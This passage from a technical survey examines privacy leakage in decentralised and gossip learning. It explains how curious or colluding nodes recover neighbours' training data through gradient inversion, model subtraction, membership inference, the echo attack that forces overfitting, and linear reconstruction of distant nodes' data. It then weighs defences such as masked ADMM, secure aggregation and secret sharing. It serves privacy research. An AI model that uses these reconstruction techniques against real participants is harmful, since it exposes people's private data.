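Narrow local data also cause problems. In He and colleagues' experiment with two groups of digits, the filter that tested models on local data was among those stuck at 50%. A node with only the digits 0 to 4 cannot tell whether a model is good at 5 to 9. In the original gossip learning setting, where each node holds a single record, RankGuard's test is impossible because a standard deviation cannot be calculated from one difference.

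RankGuard suits search unusually well because every user keeps producing new examples of what their own model should do. Gregoriadis and colleagues tested it only against attacks that make rankings worse in general. A test on past clicks would be unlikely to detect a backdoor that leaves ordinary results almost unchanged.

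## What a node's model reveals to its neighbours

Training moves a model's parameters in directions that depend on the training examples. A curious node can exploit this by comparing a model before and after a training step, which isolates the effect of a few examples, or by examining a single model for signs that its owner trained on a particular record.

### What one training step gives away

The comparison is easiest for logistic regression, a linear model that turns its score into a probability. Take a record with features $x$ and a label $y$ of 0 or 1. If the model has weights $w$ and a constant term $b$, and predicts a probability $p$ that the label is 1, one training step with step size $\gamma$ changes them by

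$$\Delta w = -\gamma\,(p-y)\,x,\qquad \Delta b=-\gamma\,(p-y).$$

Dividing the change in the weights by the change in the constant term gives the features $x$. Suppose the weights of two features change by 0.02 and 0.05 and the constant term rises by 0.1. The features were then 0.2 and 0.5, and the attacker can infer from the rise in the constant term that the label was 1. The attacker doesn't need to know the step size. In the original gossip learning setting, where each node holds one record, a single step can therefore expose all of a person's data.

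This division doesn't work for every neural network or for steps that use many examples, so attackers use a more general method, gradient inversion. They start with a guessed example $x'$ and label $y'$, compute the gradient these would produce, and adjust the guess until it matches the observed gradient:

$$\min_{x',\,y'}\;\big\|\nabla f(w;x',y')-\nabla f(w;x,y)\big\|^2 .$$

The label is often easy to find from the gradient. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* that when a classifier is trained on one example, the last layer's gradient for the correct class points in the opposite direction from those for all the other classes. Reconstructing the training data is harder when a step uses many examples, because the attacker sees only their combined gradient.

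### Colluding nodes before and after a victim

In early gossip learning, a node received a model from one peer and sent the trained version to another, so a single curious node seldom had both. Danner and Jelasity, in *Fully Distributed Privacy Preserving Mini-batch Gradient Descent Learning*, considered this reasonable protection against one attacker but pointed out that it fails when nodes collude. A model takes a random walk through the network, and if the nodes just before and after a victim share their copies, they can subtract one from the other and recover private data. Danner, Berta and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Fully Distributed Minibatch Gradient Descent with Privacy Preservation*, repeated the warning and proposed that groups of nodes add up their gradients under encryption before each step.

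If one node in ten colludes, then on 1% of its visits to a given victim, a random walk arrives from one colluding node and leaves for another. Merging makes the attack rarer. In the original protocol, a node averages the last two models it received and then trains the result, so colluding nodes must have sent both models and also receive the trained one. With random peers, this happens about once in every 1,000 models the victim sends, but it is still likely at some point in a long training run.

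A malicious node can create these conditions deliberately by reporting a falsely high age, so that its own model practically replaces the victim's, as in the state-override attack on D-PSGD. It then knows the starting point of the victim's next training step and only needs to receive the result.

### Recognising training records in a finished model

Models usually fit the examples they were trained on better than new ones. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record uses this difference to infer whether the victim trained on it. The answer can itself be sensitive, for example if all the training records come from patients with one disease.

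A common attack feeds the record to the model and measures how confident the model is in the correct answer. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $P(c)$ and the correct class is $y$, the score is

$$M=-(1-P(y))\ln P(y)-\sum_{c\neq y}P(c)\ln(1-P(c)) .$$

With two classes, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 90% scores 0.02, and one that gives it 60% scores 0.41. The attacker guesses that the victim trained on the record if the score is below a threshold. The attack works best on overfitted models, which are much more accurate on training examples than on new ones (a large generalisation error).

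In federated learning, an ordinary participant can attack only the global model, which averages everyone's updates. The model a node sends in gossip learning reflects more of that node's own training. On a 36-node torus running D-PSGD with equal merge weights, the model contains the sender's latest training step at full weight. The sender's steps from one and two rounds earlier each have a weight of 1/5, and the step before those has about 1/10. An equal average over the network would give each step 1/36. Other nodes' steps reach the model only through merges, and those from distant nodes arrive late, after repeated averaging has reduced their weight.

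Pasquini and colleagues measured how much this helps an attacker. They trained ResNet20, a neural network that classifies images, on three sets of photographs, with examples distributed evenly among the nodes. The networks included a 36-node torus, random graphs and a social network of 32 people with an average of 5.7 neighbours. Each result is an average over 16 runs with a randomly chosen attacker. The attacker used the score above with the best possible threshold. For comparison, they also ran federated learning with every node taking part in every round.

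Models learn at different speeds under federated learning and D-PSGD, so the researchers compared models with the same generalisation error. When this error was close to zero, the attack did hardly better than guessing on the federated model, but it still worked on the models that D-PSGD nodes sent their neighbours. The attack became equally ineffective against both only when the D-PSGD nodes' models were practically identical.

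Membership inference became more effective when the torus grew from 36 to 64 nodes, because each node still had only four neighbours and the rest of the network was farther away. Taking two or three training steps between merges also increased leakage. On random graphs of 36 nodes, leakage fell as the number of neighbours per node rose from 3 to 24.

### Isolating one neighbour's contribution

A curious node receives several models per round and can use some of them to strip shared knowledge from another. Let $m$ be the number of models the attacker has, including its own, and $x_v$ the victim's. Pasquini and colleagues calculate

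$$\mathring{x}_v=m\,x_v-\sum_{u\neq v}x_u .$$

Suppose a torus node holds the victim's model, with a value of 5, and four others, including its own, each with a value of 4. Isolating the victim's model gives $5\cdot5-16=9$. The victim's model differed from the others' average by 1, and the isolated version differs by 5. The calculation thus exaggerates whatever sets the victim apart, and the researchers use the result to estimate what the victim's own data contributed.

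Early in training, isolating the victim's contribution worked worse than attacking the received model directly, because the nodes' models differed too much for their average to represent what the network had in common. As the models converged, isolating the contribution made membership inference much more accurate, until the models fully agreed and there was nothing left to isolate. The attacker can measure how far apart the received models are and choose the better attack in each round.

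### Recovering a gradient exactly

An attacker that shares enough neighbours with a victim can replace this estimate with an exact calculation. If it received all the models that went into the victim's D-PSGD merge, it can repeat the merge and subtract the result from the next model the victim sends.

For example, suppose a victim averages its own model, the attacker's and a third node's, with values of 3, 6 and 0. The attacker receives the other two models, so it can calculate that the average is 3. If the victim next sends 2.8, its training step was −0.2, and dividing by the step size gives the gradient. A federated learning server can obtain the same gradient, so the attacker can run the same gradient inversion. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to reconstruct images from batches of 16 photographs, and the results were as good as a federated server's would have been.

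If the attacker doesn't know who the victim's neighbours are, it can try different groups of the models it received in the previous round and pick the group whose average is closest to the victim's new model, since one training step changes a model only slightly. Two consecutive rounds of contact are enough, so changing neighbours doesn't necessarily prevent the attack.

In two situations, the attacker doesn't need the neighbours' models. If all nodes start from the same parameters, it knows the victim's model before the first step. Once the nodes' models have converged, its own model is the same as the victim's. Starting from different parameters would prevent the first case but could harm learning. The second is harder to avoid because merging is meant to make the models converge.

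### Making a victim overfit

A malicious node can make its victim's models more revealing. In the echo attack, which requires no data or training by the attacker, it isolates the victim's contribution and sends the result to all its neighbours, including the victim. In the example above, it would send 9. If the victim's three other neighbours each hold 4, the next merge moves the victim from 5 to $(5+9+4+4+4)/5=5.2$, farther from the others. An honest merge would have moved it closer, to 4.2. The victim keeps relearning its own examples and begins to memorise them.

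Pasquini and colleagues report that the attack increased generalisation error fourfold. In their more detailed account of a 36-node torus, the victim's average error was about ten times that of other nodes. Membership inference remained effective even after the nodes had converged on a common model, because the echoes had pulled that model toward the victim's data.

Victims with few neighbours leaked most, since the attacker's model had more weight in their merges. Clipping limits the influence of other poisoned models, but it tended to make this attack worse because it also reduces what honest neighbours contribute, which keeps the victim's model closer to its own data. In federated learning, an ordinary participant cannot echo another's update because it never receives one.

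### Sparse graphs or dense ones

Both sparse and dense networks are vulnerable to these attacks. In a sparse network, a node's model consists largely of what it and a few neighbours have learned, which makes membership inference easier. Adding links mixes in more data from other nodes, but it also sends each model to more potential attackers and gives each attacker more models to subtract. In a fully connected network, a model is no more specific to its node than in federated learning, but every node can recover every other node's gradients. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no graph protects nodes from a curious peer as well as federated learning protects them from a curious participant.

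Any neighbour can run membership inference, but exact gradient recovery requires the attacker to be linked to all the victim's other neighbours. This never happens on the 36-node torus, where no two neighbours share a neighbour. On a random graph where each of the 36 nodes has 24 neighbours, the chance that two given neighbours are linked to exactly the same other nodes is roughly one in 290 million. Gradient recovery is therefore a serious threat mainly in fully connected networks and where attackers can choose their own links. Pasquini and colleagues assume they can, since most decentralised protocols don't restrict who connects to whom.

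### Membership inference on changing graphs

Pasquini and colleagues ran most of their experiments on fixed graphs with synchronous rounds. Touat, Nicolas and colleagues tested asynchronous gossip in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024, later revised), using 150 nodes, or 60 for the largest image task. Three of the four datasets contained images, and the fourth contained shopping records from which the model predicted a type of customer.

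The attacker saw every node's current model at regular intervals and used the same kind of confidence score. The researchers gave the attacker the best threshold for each victim, which a real attacker couldn't calculate without knowing the victim's data. The results are therefore an upper limit for this attack, though not for membership inference in general.

In the static tests, each node kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other tests, each time a node woke up, it swapped places in the graph with a random neighbour before doing anything else. The table compares the two setups when each node has only two neighbours. The ranges cover the four datasets. Random guessing would give an attack accuracy of 50%.

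| Two neighbours per node | Fixed graph | Changing graph |
|---|---|---|
| Best average accuracy on new examples | 15.8–76.4% | 30.4–80.9% |
| Attack accuracy | 72.0–98.8% | 67.0–94.6% |
| Training records identified, with 1% false alarms | 2.0–91.8% | 2.0–20.3% |

Changing the graph improved both accuracy and privacy, but the attack was still very effective, at 94.6% accuracy. The last row matters because an attacker may care more about a few confident identifications than about average accuracy. To test the worst case, the researchers also planted mislabelled examples, which models tend to memorise. On most datasets, a changing graph made these examples only slightly harder to identify. The shopping records were the only dataset with a large improvement.

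More neighbours also helped. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a changing graph with 10 neighbours per node gave nearly the same privacy and accuracy as a fixed graph with 25, while nodes sent 60% fewer models. Changing the graph helped less as the number of neighbours grew, because each node already received models from a large part of the network.

With five neighbours per node, Touat and colleagues also compared ordinary gossip with an alternative in which a node stores the models it receives, merges them all at once, trains the merged model and sends it to every neighbour. The alternative raised the best accuracy from 29.9–82.6% to 35.4–88.4% across the datasets, while attack accuracy fell slightly, from 63.5–94.1% to 62.7–92.9%. It also sends more messages, so part of the gain may come from the extra communication.

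Uneven data across nodes made the leakage worse. On the shopping records, very uneven data reduced the best accuracy from 77.4% to 52.4% and made membership inference more effective throughout training. A changing graph helped here too, and its results often came close to those of a fixed graph with more even data but never fully matched them.

Overfitting early in training had a lasting effect on leakage. On the shopping records, generalisation error peaked early and then fell, but the accuracy of membership inference did not fall correspondingly. Models with the same generalisation error could also leak very different amounts. This complicates the earlier comparison with federated learning, which matched models by their current generalisation error, even though some may have overfitted more than others earlier in training.

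### When faster mixing lowers leakage

Touat and colleagues attribute their results to how quickly merging mixes the nodes' models. A fixed graph with two neighbours per node consists of one or more rings. On a single ring of 150 nodes, merging alone takes about 7,900 rounds to reduce the disagreement between models a hundredfold. It would take about eight rounds if all nodes moved to random places on the ring every round. The swaps in the experiments rearrange the graph more gradually, so the real difference is smaller.

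Faster mixing dilutes a node's older training steps with other nodes' training, which lowers leakage to an attacker that examines each model separately. It helps most when the graph is sparse and the models still differ. It does not dilute the latest step, because the node takes that step after merging and sends it at full weight.

Faster mixing may help an attacker that subtracts models, because as the nodes' models become more alike, the attacker's own model becomes a better estimate of what the victim's model was before its latest step. Touat and colleagues didn't test subtraction, so their results don't show whether faster mixing reduces leakage to this kind of attacker.

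Their attacker also saw every model from the start, so adding neighbours couldn't reveal anything more to it. A single curious node, however, receives more models with 25 neighbours than with 2. Changing the graph doesn't increase the number of models it receives, but it does expose more nodes. Over 250 synchronous rounds with two neighbours, a curious node on a fixed graph receives 250 models from each neighbour. With random new neighbours every round, it still receives 500 models in total, but only three or four from each of the other 149 nodes.

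### Training without exposing individual gradients

Yu and colleagues argue that decentralised training can leak less than federated learning if it replaces averaging with distributed optimisation. They studied two related methods, ADMM (short for "alternating direction method of multipliers") and its primal-dual relative, PDMM. These treat training as a single problem with a constraint on each link: the two nodes must end up with the same model. Each node minimises its own loss plus terms that penalise disagreement, and updates auxiliary variables that steer neighbours toward each other. When node $i$ has solved its part, its gradient satisfies

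$$\nabla f_i(w_i)=-\rho\,d_i\,w_i-\sum_j B_{ij}\,z_{ij},$$

where $w_i$ is its model, $d_i$ its number of neighbours, $\rho$ a constant, and $z_{ij}$ the auxiliary variable for its link to node $j$. $B_{ij}$ is 1 at one end of the link and −1 at the other.

An eavesdropper can work out the models from the messages, and one who also knows all the auxiliary variables can calculate the gradient. The nodes therefore choose random starting values for these variables, exchange them once over encrypted channels and then send only the changes. The unknown starting values act as a fixed mask on each gradient and do not change the model that training converges to.

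Some information still leaks because the mask never changes. Suppose a node's gradients in two rounds are 5 and 3 and its mask is 100. The attacker can calculate 105 and 103, so it learns that the gradient fell by 2 but not that it was 5. When the attacker adds up the masked gradients, the masks at the two ends of each link also cancel, apart from an amount it can calculate, so it can recover the sum of the gradients over all the honest nodes. If the colluding nodes cut the honest ones into separate groups, it can recover the sum over each group.

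Yu and colleagues measured leakage by mutual information, which is how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the private data. They proved that

$$I(\text{data};\text{messages in ADMM or PDMM})\;\le\; I(\text{data};\text{messages in federated learning}),$$

where the attacker controls some participants and intercepts all unencrypted messages. On the federated side, this attacker sees every individual gradient.

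In tests with 50 nodes, each training a small neural network on two examples, gradient inversion produced worse images from gradient differences than from full gradients. Subtracting two gradients largely cancels the part that identifies the label, so the attacker has to try every possible label. The differences shrink as training converges, which made reconstructions late in training especially poor. Membership inference was less successful than it was against federated learning.

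For logistic regression, the advantage disappeared. The changes in the gradients for $w$ and $b$ between two rounds are both multiples of the change in $p$, so dividing the first by the second gives $x$, as before. When a node has one record, a single gradient difference is enough to recover it. ADMM and PDMM therefore add no protection in the setting for which gossip learning was invented, with linear models and one record per person.

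The advantage also shrinks as more nodes collude. A curious node knows the starting values on its own links, so if all of a victim's neighbours collude, they can remove its mask completely. The same collusion also exposes the victim's gradients under D-PSGD.

### Where the two sides disagree

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024) argue in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* that decentralisation can reduce privacy leakage even with ordinary averaging. In their analysis, one curious node receives only its neighbours' gradients, while a curious federated server receives every node's. If the nodes' gradients are independent, average leakage per node is proportional to the share of possible links that exist, so with 40% of the links it is 40% of the leakage to the server.

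This average includes both neighbours, whose gradients the attacker sees in full, and other nodes, about which it learns nothing. The formula counts only gradients that arrive directly from neighbours, not what later averages reveal about nodes farther away. In experiments with 10 nodes, gradient inversion produced clearer images as links were added, and in a fully connected network the images were nearly as good as those reconstructed from the server's data.

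| | Pasquini and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised training | Nodes average models | Nodes average gradients | ADMM or PDMM with secret starting values |
| Attacker | One node that can choose its neighbours | One node in a given position | Colluding nodes that also intercept messages |
| Federated comparison | A participant who sees only the global model, and a server | A server that sees every gradient | An attacker that sees every gradient |
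| Conclusion | A peer learns more than a participant and can match a server | A peer learns less than a server unless the graph is fully connected | The attacker never learns more, and learns less about neural networks |

The first two columns are compatible because a peer sees more than a federated participant and at most as much as a federated server. Ji and colleagues' own ranking supports this, since federated learning leaks least if encryption lets the server see only the sum of the updates. The two sides disagree about whether to assume a trustworthy server and whether attackers can choose their links. Ji and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume a trustworthy server, since many people choose decentralised learning because they have no server they trust.

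They also object that Pasquini and colleagues relied on a single membership inference attack. When they ran two such attacks on both kinds of system, the results were inconsistent. But gradient recovery depends on subtraction, so doubts about membership inference don't affect it.

The third column concerns a different training method. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in their survey, *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, that most decentralised systems average separately trained models and that few studies had explored methods such as ADMM and PDMM. Gossip learning is one of the averaging methods, so the protection proved in the theorem by Yu and colleagues doesn't extend to its nodes.

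For a network of 100 nodes, the choice between gossip and federated learning depends on who is likely to be curious. Suppose five nodes are curious but don't collude. If the nodes gossip on a torus, these five receive individual models from at most 20 others. If the nodes contact random peers instead of fixed neighbours, the five eventually receive models from nearly every node. In federated learning, they would receive none, but a curious server would receive all 100.

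## Reconstructing the data of distant nodes

El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, showed how a curious node on a fixed graph can calculate the data of nodes that are not its neighbours. The curious node receives models only from its neighbours, but these models mix in values from farther away, so it can treat each message as a linear equation in the private values of all nodes.

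Take the line A–B–C again, and suppose that the nodes only average and don't train. A holds 4, B holds 7 and C holds 1. The middle node, B, gives equal weight to all three values. In the first round, B sends A its value, 7. B then merges and gets (4 + 7 + 1)/3 = 4, which it sends in the second round. A knows how B merges and already has two of the three values, so it can solve for the third:

$$3\cdot 4-4-7=1 .$$

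A now knows C's value, although C never sent it anything.

### Finding the exposed nodes in advance

After $t$ merges, node $v$ holds $\sum_u (W^t)_{vu}\,x_u$, where $x_u$ is node $u$'s private value and $W^t$ is the gossip matrix multiplied by itself $t$ times. The attacker writes the weights behind each value it knows as one row of a knowledge matrix $K$ and collects the values themselves in a vector $y$, so that $Kx=y$. In the example,

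$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=\begin{pmatrix}4\\7\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row is A's own value and the other two are B's messages. Only $y$ depends on the private data. The matrix $K$ follows from the graph and the merge weights, so the attacker can work out which nodes are exposed before anyone sends a message. It uses row reduction, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations that adds multiples of rows to one another until they are as simple as possible. A row that ends up with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else corresponds to an exposed node. Here every row has this form, so A can recover all three values.

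Now suppose B has another neighbour, D, and every link has a merge weight of 1/4. C and D have interchangeable positions, so their values have equal weight in every message that B sends. However many messages A collects, $K$ reduces to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and some rows of zeros. The last row gives A the sum of C's and D's values, but neither value separately. If A learns one of them in some other way, it also has the other.

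Adding a node can remove this protection. If a fifth node, E, joins with a single link to D, D mixes with E while C does not, so C and D no longer have equal weight in B's later messages. After four messages from B, A can solve for all five values. El Mrini and colleagues also found that in other small graphs, one extra node could expose all the others or hide many of them. They know of no simple property of a graph that predicts which nodes are exposed.

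Control theorists had studied the same matrix much earlier. In *Distributed Function Calculation and Consensus using Linear Iterative Strategies*, Sundaram and Hadjicostis proved that on a fixed graph, with almost any choice of weights, a node can recover the starting value of every node that has a path to it. In a network of $N$ nodes, a node with $d$ neighbours needs at most $N - d$ rounds, which is two rounds for A in the three-node line. They presented this as useful because it lets every node calculate any function of the values, not only their average.

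The word "almost" matters because protocols often use equal weights, which can create exceptions like C and D. In *Design of Communication Networks for Distributed Computation with Privacy Guarantees*, Pequito, Kar and colleagues looked for such exceptions. They chose merge weights that limit how many values a node can recover beyond those of its neighbours. This can conflict with reaching agreement. Agreement is easiest to guarantee if nodes give some weight to their own values, but that weight can also make more values recoverable.

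### Adding the training steps

During training, every node changes its model between merges, so each round adds new unknowns. An attacker with three neighbours in a network of 31 nodes receives three messages per round, but the other nodes take 30 new training steps. El Mrini and colleagues make the problem solvable by assuming that each node's step stays nearly the same from round to round. This leaves 30 unknowns in total, and every further message helps determine them.

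Suppose all models on the line A–B–C start at 0. In every round, B's training step adds 2 to its model and C's adds 1. A sends 3 in the first round and B sends 2. B then merges, which gives (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2, trains again and sends 4. A first subtracts its own influence, a third of the 3 it sent, which leaves 3. This remainder contains B's latest step in full and a third of each of the earlier steps by B and C:

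$$3=\tfrac43\,g_B+\tfrac13\,g_C .$$

A knows from the first message that $g_B=2$, so $g_C=1$.

If B's second step had been 2.1 instead, B would have sent 4.1 and A would have calculated 1.3 for C. A change of 5% in B's step thus causes an error of 30% in the estimate of C's. To reduce such errors, the attacker can collect more messages than it strictly needs and choose the steps that fit all of them best. The least-squares solution is

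$$\hat g=(K^{\top}K)^{-1}K^{\top}\hat y ,$$

where $\hat y$ contains the messages after the attacker has subtracted its own influence. The knowledge matrix is different from before. For a message that neighbour $v$ sends in round $t$, counting from zero, its row is row $v$ of

$$I+W_H+W_H^2+\dots+W_H^t ,$$

where $W_H$ is the part of the gossip matrix that covers all nodes except the attacker. El Mrini and colleagues also derived a version that accounts for correlated errors between messages, but it worked about equally well.

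The attacker then uses gradient inversion to reconstruct the training examples from the estimated steps.

Merging several times between training steps speeds up agreement but also makes this attack easier. The attacker receives several messages while the training steps stay fixed, so the problem becomes more like plain averaging.

### How far the attack reached

El Mrini and colleagues first tested plain averaging. On random graphs, a single attacker typically recovered the values of many nodes beyond its neighbours. Attackers recovered a larger share when the graph had more links or when two or three of them worked together. The researchers also tested a Facebook graph of one user's friends and the friendships among them. There, the attacker usually recovered the values of the vast majority of its own community, and sometimes values from other communities.

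The best predictor of the attacker's success was its number of neighbours, which had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the share of nodes exposed, both on random graphs of 50 nodes and on a Facebook graph of 148 people. Distance from the attacker gave some protection, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.44 on the random graphs and −0.51 on the Facebook graph. The attack can also be quick. On a 50-node graph with links only between nearby nodes, messages after the eighth round exposed no new nodes.

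In the training tests, each node held one image. The attackers waited until the model was close to convergence and then collected messages for about as many rounds as the longest distance in the graph. One test used a network of marriages between 15 families in fifteenth-century Florence. Most nodes could reconstruct a large share of the other nodes' photographs, although the researchers' threshold for success was lenient, allowing a typical pixel error of about 32% of the full brightness range.

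One test used a line of 31 nodes with the attacker at one end. With logistic regression, the attacker could reconstruct recognisable photographs from nodes up to 28 hops away. With a small convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, it could reconstruct handwritten digits from up to 26 hops away.

If the merge weights on such a line are 1/3, as in the earlier examples, a training step taken 28 hops away first reaches the attacker with a weight of $(1/3)^{27}$, or about one part in 7.6 trillion. Recovering this contribution requires very precise messages and training steps that stay almost constant, so ordinary rounding or compression of the models would probably hide the most distant nodes.

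These tests used tiny step sizes, $10^{-5}$ on the Florentine graph and $10^{-6}$ for the convolutional network. With larger steps, the gradients changed too much between rounds for accurate reconstruction. El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge that real training doesn't usually satisfy their assumption of constant steps, though the attack tolerates small violations. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, consider this a limit on the attack's precision in realistic training.

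### What random peers take away from the attacker

Gossip learning with random peers removes two of the attack's assumptions and leaves the other three largely unchanged.

| Assumption | Gossip learning with random, asynchronous peers |
|---|---|
| The attacker knows the graph and all merge weights | No longer holds, because other nodes' merges are hidden from it |
| All nodes merge in common rounds | No longer holds, because nodes merge when a model arrives |
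| Training steps are small and steady | Depends on the step size and the data |
| Each node holds one example | True in the original protocol, but not in most later experiments |
| Models are near convergence | Holds late in training |

Not knowing the merge weights hinders the attacker most. Suppose A receives 7 from B and later receives 4, and B merges each arriving model with its own at equal weight. Even if B does no training in between, A cannot tell which models B merged. If B merged one model, its value was 1. If B merged two, with values $u$ and then $w$, A knows only that $u+2w=9$, so the values could have been 1 and 4, or 5 and 2. A also doesn't know which nodes sent the models, and if B weights models by age, A doesn't know the weights either.

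Trying every possible history of pushes is hopeless. In a network of 100 nodes, each push has 9,900 possible sender-receiver pairs, so ten pushes have about $10^{40}$ possible histories.

Random contacts protect distant nodes only as long as the attacker doesn't know which nodes contacted each other. El Mrini and colleagues point out that their attack on averaging also works on a changing graph if the attacker knows the gossip matrix for each round. The attacker then multiplies these matrices together instead of taking powers of a single one. *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (2025) uses the same substitution to analyse privacy on changing graphs. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (2025) also describes the attacker's knowledge as linear equations, and assumes that the attacker knows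 the merge weights and which nodes were online.

This is a sensible assumption for a privacy guarantee, because contact patterns are hard to keep secret. Links between hospitals or social media accounts may be public, and colluding nodes can combine what they know about their own merges. El Mrini and colleagues add that even a published spectral gap can help a node infer links elsewhere in the graph. In gossip learning, anyone who can observe network traffic may see which devices contact each other, though not the contents of their messages or the merge weights.

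The lack of common rounds is a weaker obstacle to reconstruction. Dekker, Erkin and Conti (2023), in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning*, studied nodes that wake at random times and learn only the sum of their neighbours' values. Colluding nodes could still sometimes solve for a neighbour's value, because they knew which nodes each sum included. Yu and colleagues explain that inactivity can even help attackers. An inactive node's value doesn't change, so the attackers can combine several sums that contain the same unknown.

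Yu and colleagues also showed that attackers don't always need to know the merge weights. Their method recovers both the weights and the neighbours' models, even when encryption reveals only weighted sums. Merge weights are usually simple fractions, so multiplying them by a common denominator turns them into small whole numbers, which the attacker can search for with techniques from code-breaking.

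In tests on random networks of 10 nodes and 20 links, with six nodes colluding, the candidates included all the correct weights in 98% of trials. But the candidates numbered about 1,500 on average, and the attackers often couldn't narrow them to one. The method also needs at least as many colluding nodes as honest targets in the part of the graph under attack. It works on one round at a time and reaches only direct neighbours. It recovers exact training steps only in the first round, when every node starts from the same model.

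Neither of these later attacks recovers a distant node's data from merges that the attacker doesn't know about. El Mrini and colleagues' attack therefore still threatens distant nodes mainly in D-PSGD on a fixed, known graph.

The other assumptions offer gossip learning less protection. In the original protocol, each node holds one record and the step size shrinks as a model ages, so conditions late in training may suit the attack. Giving each node more examples may not help much either. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128 by passively observing one round of honest training. However, their attack starts from the gradient itself, and it is unclear how well it would work on a gradient estimated by least squares.

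With random peers, a curious node also eventually comes into direct contact with nearly every other node. El Mrini and colleagues warn that this may make changing graphs more vulnerable.

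## Secure aggregation during a merge

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let a node compute the sum of several models without seeing the individual models. It cannot protect a pairwise merge, because a node that has its own model $x$ and the average $m$ can compute the other model as $2m-x$. For example, if the node's model is 4 and the average is 6, its partner's model was 8. Encryption can hide the partner's model in transit, but not after the node obtains the average.

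Li, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adaptive Differentially Quantized Subspace Perturbation (ADQSP)* that if all participants except one collude and the average is exact, they can subtract their own values and recover the remaining participant's value. An exact merge therefore protects a model only if it includes at least two models that the attacker doesn't know. Gossip learning usually merges two models at a time, so it has to form larger groups before it can use secure aggregation.

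### Masks that cancel

Suppose three neighbours, A, B and C, hold the values 5, 2 and 8, and a fourth node needs their sum. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one node adds to its value and the other subtracts. Let A and B agree on 3, A and C on −2, and B and C on 5.

| Node | Value | Calculation | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 + 3 − 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 − 3 + 5 | 4 |
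| C | 8 | 8 + 2 − 5 | 5 |
| Sum | 15 | | 15 |

The fourth node receives 6, 4 and 5, which still add up to 15. It can add its own model and divide by four, as in an ordinary merge.

Small masks would still reveal each value approximately. Real protocols therefore convert parameters to whole numbers, draw masks uniformly at random from a range of $q$ numbers, and send only the remainder after dividing the masked value by $q$. Every possible message is then equally likely, whatever the true value. The range must be large enough to hold the true sum, and converting to whole numbers loses a little precision.

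Two nodes don't need to send each other a whole mask, which would be as long as a model. They can use Diffie–Hellman key agreement instead. One node picks a secret $a$ and publishes $g^a$, the other picks $b$ and publishes $g^b$, and both can then compute

$$(g^b)^a=(g^a)^b .$$

The arithmetic uses remainders of very large numbers, so an eavesdropper who sees both published values cannot feasibly compute the result. Both nodes seed a random number generator with this result, so they generate the same mask.

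Masked models need not be longer than ordinary ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks* that in a fully connected network, each node needs to send only one bit per bit of the sum. Perfect secrecy also requires each node to hold at least one secret key bit per bit of the sum. Protocols avoid this requirement by relying on short seeds.

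On a sparse graph, a node's neighbours add up different sets of models, so a mask that cancels at one neighbour may not cancel at another. *Optimal Communication Rate of Secure Aggregation over Ring Networks with Pairwise Keys* (2026) shows that on a ring of five or more nodes, where each pair of nodes has its own independent key, each node must send two bits per bit of the sum, in effect a differently masked copy for each neighbour. This adds no traffic if the node already sends each neighbour a separate message, but it doubles the traffic of a radio that could reach both with one broadcast.

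### When a node drops out

Suppose C goes offline before it sends its message. The fourth node receives 6 and 4, which add up to 10 instead of 7, because the masks that A and B share with C no longer cancel. With realistic masks, the result would be a random number.

The fourth node could abandon the merge and keep its own model, or A and B could reveal the masks they share with C. But if C's message was only late, the fourth node could remove the revealed masks from it and read the 8. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (2025) describes a protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues as pioneering work on masking in federated learning. That protocol prevents this leak by adding a second, personal mask to each model. The other participants help remove this mask only if the model arrived in time.

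A or B could also drop out before revealing anything. Secret sharing handles this by distributing pieces of a secret in advance. In Shamir's scheme, a node hides the secret in a polynomial. To share the number 7 among three nodes so that any two can recover it, the node picks a random line that equals 7 at $x=0$, such as $7+3x$, and gives the others the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but one point alone is consistent with every possible secret.

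With a polynomial of degree $t-1$, any $t$ nodes can recover the secret, but $t-1$ colluding nodes learn nothing about it. A higher threshold $t$ therefore protects against more colluders but tolerates fewer dropouts.

Nodes can also add shares of different secrets. If another node hides the number 1 in the line $1+2x$, the three holders receive 3, 5 and 7. Each holder adds its two shares, which gives 13, 18 and 23. These lie on the line $8+5x$, so the holders can recover the sum, 8, without learning either secret. A group can split whole models into shares this way instead of masking them, but this requires much more computation.

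### Secure mini-batches in Szeged

In 2018, Danner and colleagues at the University of Szeged developed a secure sum for gossip learning. A temporary group of nodes trains the model on the sum of its members' gradients. This protects a victim in the group from colluding nodes that hold the model just before and after it, because they see only the group's combined effect.

1. The node that receives the model becomes the root of a tree. It recruits one random neighbour, which recruits another, until they form a short chain. From there the tree branches, and each new member receives the model.
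2. Each member computes a gradient on its own record and randomly rounds every entry to −1, 0 or 1.
3. It splits the result into $S$ random shares that add up to it, encrypts each for a different one of the $S$ nearest members on its path to the root, and sends them all to the next member on that path.
4. That member decrypts the share meant for it, combines the shares from its branches with its own gradient, and passes new shares toward the root. Paillier encryption lets it add encrypted numbers without decrypting them.
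5. The root decrypts the total, updates the model and sends it on.

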